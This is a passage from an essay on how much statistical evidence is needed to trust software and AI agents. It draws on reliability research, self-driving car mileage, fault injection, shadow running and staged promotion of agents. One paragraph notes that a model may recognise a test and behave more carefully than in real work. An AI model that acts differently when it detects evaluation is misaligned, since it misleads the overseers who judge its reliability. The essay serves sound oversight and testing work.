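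Testing still takes too long even when faults are fixed as they are found. In a military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up early, which leaves the rarer ones. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

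They also calculate what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after a clean record. If a system has run for a time *t* without failing, its chance of running for a further time *s* is *t*/(*t* + *s*), so it has an even chance of running for another *t*. After 190 nights without a failure, a nightly backup script would have a 34% chance of getting through another full year. An observer can reasonably expect a higher chance only with good evidence from elsewhere, such as a long record with very similar systems.

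Kalra and Paddock applied the rule to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven, so self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

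The software researcher Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly, because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini (2025) replied that proving a car safe before its mass release is a different problem from judging a fleet already on the road. Waymo's record illustrates both points. Quartz (2026) reports that its cars had driven over 220 million miles by March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers on the same routes. This is strong evidence about serious crashes, but by Kalra and Paddock's standard, it is too few miles to settle the death rate, even if there had been no deaths.

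Common failures are quicker to measure than rare ones. Waymo (2026) found a statistically significant drop in airbag crashes in Atlanta after 5.4 million miles. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries on average, and a 30% chance of having none. Even if Waymo had none there, that would be weak evidence of how well it avoids the worst crashes.

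### Which jobs need such evidence

Most operational jobs need far less. The tolerances in the next table are only examples, but they show how much the requirement depends on whether somebody can detect and reverse a failure.

| Job | Runs a year | Tolerable failures | Clean runs needed | Time on one job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software release with automatic rollback | 1,000 | 10 a year | 300 | 4 months |
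| Nightly backup with a daily restore test | 365 | 4 a year | 270 | 9 months |
| Nightly backup that nobody tests | 365 | 1 in 10 years | 11,000 | 30 years |
| Permanent deletion of customer data | 1,000 | 1 in 100 years | 300,000 | 300 years |

The restore test reduces the evidence a team needs about the agent by a factor of 40. This strongly supports the engineering view, since building the test takes days and watching the agent would take decades. Regulators have used the same approach. Under British nuclear guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cite, a plant's designers could never assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any greater reliability had to come from separate safety mechanisms.

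Standards for critical software set strict targets but don't provide a way to prove that software meets them. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but says that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. It also prescribes good development practices, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the standard's users still could not agree on what following those practices proved about a finished system.

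### Why a trial may not carry over

A team can collect 3,000 runs quickly by testing on copies. If each run takes 20 minutes and 100 copies work in parallel, the trial takes ten hours. Butler and Finelli accept that this can work for jobs that run rarely and take little time to test. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out that fast simulation shifts the doubt to whether the simulated system is realistic and whether the program that grades the results is correct.

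Repeating the same tasks also gives less information than running different ones. Suppose the 3,000 runs are 100 tasks done 30 times each. Agents tend to get the same result each time they repeat a task. If an agent always did, the trial would contain only 100 independent results, and the bound for a new task would be 3% instead of 0.1%.

The test tasks may also differ from the work the agent will later do. An agent could pass 300 ordinary releases and still fail half of the releases that fall during the end-of-quarter accounts. If such releases make up one in 50, its failure rate in service is 1%. Ten hours of testing won't include an expired certificate or a disk that fills over five months unless the testers set it up.

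A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Fake customer names, an unusually tidy database or the absence of other users could reveal that a trial isn't real. If the model is then more careful than it would be in real work, the trial overstates its reliability, and more runs of the same kind won't correct the error.

The agent also changes. Pan, Hong and Xie treat evidence as valid only for the exact configuration that produced it, and want the affected parts retested whenever the model, instructions, tools or workflow change. A supplier can update a model or its harness without changing the product's name, so a team needs to fix the version where it can and record it for every run. If a new version arrived every four months, a nightly job would complete about 120 runs on each. Even if none failed, the team could show only that the version's failure rate was below 2.5%.

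Strigini agrees that it is normally wrong to assume that a system doesn't change. He still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that fails under the most favourable assumptions is certainly too optimistic.

### Better evidence than waiting

A team can test an agent by shadow running, in which it works in parallel with an engineer. The agent sees the live system and proposes commands, which the harness records but doesn't run. This tests the agent on real tasks, with each kind appearing as often as it actually occurs. However, the agent never sees the effects of its proposals, and once the engineer does something different, the two are no longer working on the same problem. Shadow running therefore tests diagnosis and first steps better than long repairs.

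Causing faults deliberately provides evidence about rare conditions much faster than waiting for them. Suppose a database password expires once a year, and the team wants a silent backup failure from this cause less than once in ten years. Showing this by waiting would take 30 years without a silent failure. Instead, the team can expire the password in 30 varied trials. If the agent's script raises an alarm every time, the chance that it stays silent after an expiry is below about 10%, which meets the team's target. The trials provide no evidence about faults nobody thought to create. Pan, Hong and Xie also propose that testers corrupt the agent's memory and offer it tools it isn't authorised to use, then check whether the surrounding system detects the problem, contains it and recovers.

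A trial's average cost can miss rare, severe harm, so that harm needs to be assessed separately. Suppose an agent causes a $500 problem in one run out of 100 and a $5 million loss in one out of 10,000. Its true average cost is $505 a run, but a trial of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of containing no severe loss and measuring an average of about $5. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues treat avoiding any decline in safety as a hard constraint. A team can learn more from near misses, such as when permissions block an agent's attempt to delete data, because they happen more often than the losses themselves.

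### An agent promoted in stages

Gradual release of an agent can combine these methods. For example, a firm that makes 50 software releases per working day, or 12,500 a year, might use an agent to make them and want fewer than 1 in 1,000 to cause errors that customers notice. At each stage, the firm gives the agent more power and sets in advance how many failures it will permit.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Runs | Failures permitted | Failure rate shown | Working days |
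|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | Work on a copy, with 30 variations of each of ten faults | 300 | 0 | Under 10% for each fault | 1 |
| Shadow | Propose only | 500 | 1 | Under 1 in 100 | 10 |
| Approval | Act after an engineer agrees | 1,300 | 2 | Under 1 in 200 | 26 |
| Limited release | Act alone on a tenth of the servers | 3,900 | 3 | Under 1 in 500 | 78 |
| Full release | Act alone on all servers | 10,600 | 5 | Under 1 in 1,000 | 212 |

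In the shadow and approval stages, a harmful proposal counts as a failure even if an engineer stops it. An agent that exceeds the failure limit goes back a stage. This stopping rule limits the damage even when the earlier evidence was misleading. For example, an agent that fails once in 100 releases has a 4% chance of passing the shadow stage. If it reached full release, its sixth failure would come after about 12 working days. If each rollback took five minutes, those six failures would cause 30 minutes of downtime, which is within the yearly error budget of a service with a 99.99% availability target.

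Any permanent loss of data, or any attempt by the agent to exceed its authority, would end the promotion at once. But even if the last four stages produced no severe events in 16,300 releases, the upper bound on their rate would be 1 in 5,400 releases, which at this firm could still mean two a year. The schedule can justify letting the agent release software with a rollback ready, but not letting it delete data permanently.

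The four stages after the planted faults take about 16 months. If the firm switched to a new model every four months, no version would get past the limited release. It could keep one version for longer, or start each new version at a later stage because its predecessors did well. For someone who knows only that all *n* previous products of a method succeeded, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will succeed at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After three successful versions that is 80%, which might justify a shorter shadow stage but not going straight to full release.

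### The comparison with hiring people

One objection is that it is unfair to require 3,000 clean database changes from an agent when firms hire engineers after a few interviews.

The objection is right about jobs where failures are reversible and the realistic alternative is a person who also makes mistakes. In those jobs, the agent only has to match that person. HEART, the British method for estimating human error, puts the error rate for changing a system by following procedures at 0.3%, and 1,000 runs without an error would show that an agent does no worse. Waiting for stronger proof also has a downside. In a scenario from RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, cars go on sale when they are 10% safer than the average driver, and save an estimated 1.1 million lives by 2070. Most of those lives are saved only if the cars become about 90% safer by 2035, as the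 scenario assumes, so it supports early release only for a system that keeps improving.

An interview, though, is only a small part of the evidence about a new engineer. Employers have long experience with how people with similar training behave, which gives them the kind of well-founded prior belief that Littlewood and Strigini require. They have much less experience with a new model, and its mistakes may not resemble its predecessor's. New engineers also usually start with limited access and have colleagues check their work, so in practice they too are promoted in stages.

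Agents have an advantage over engineers because firms running the same version of an agent can pool their evidence, whereas one engineer's record is weak evidence about another's. If 1,000 firms pooled the results of their nightly backups, they would have 3,000 runs in three days. They would have to use similar harnesses and report every success and failure. Those runs would reflect only three days' conditions, but after a year the pool would contain 365,000 runs, far more than one firm could collect from its own nightly backups.
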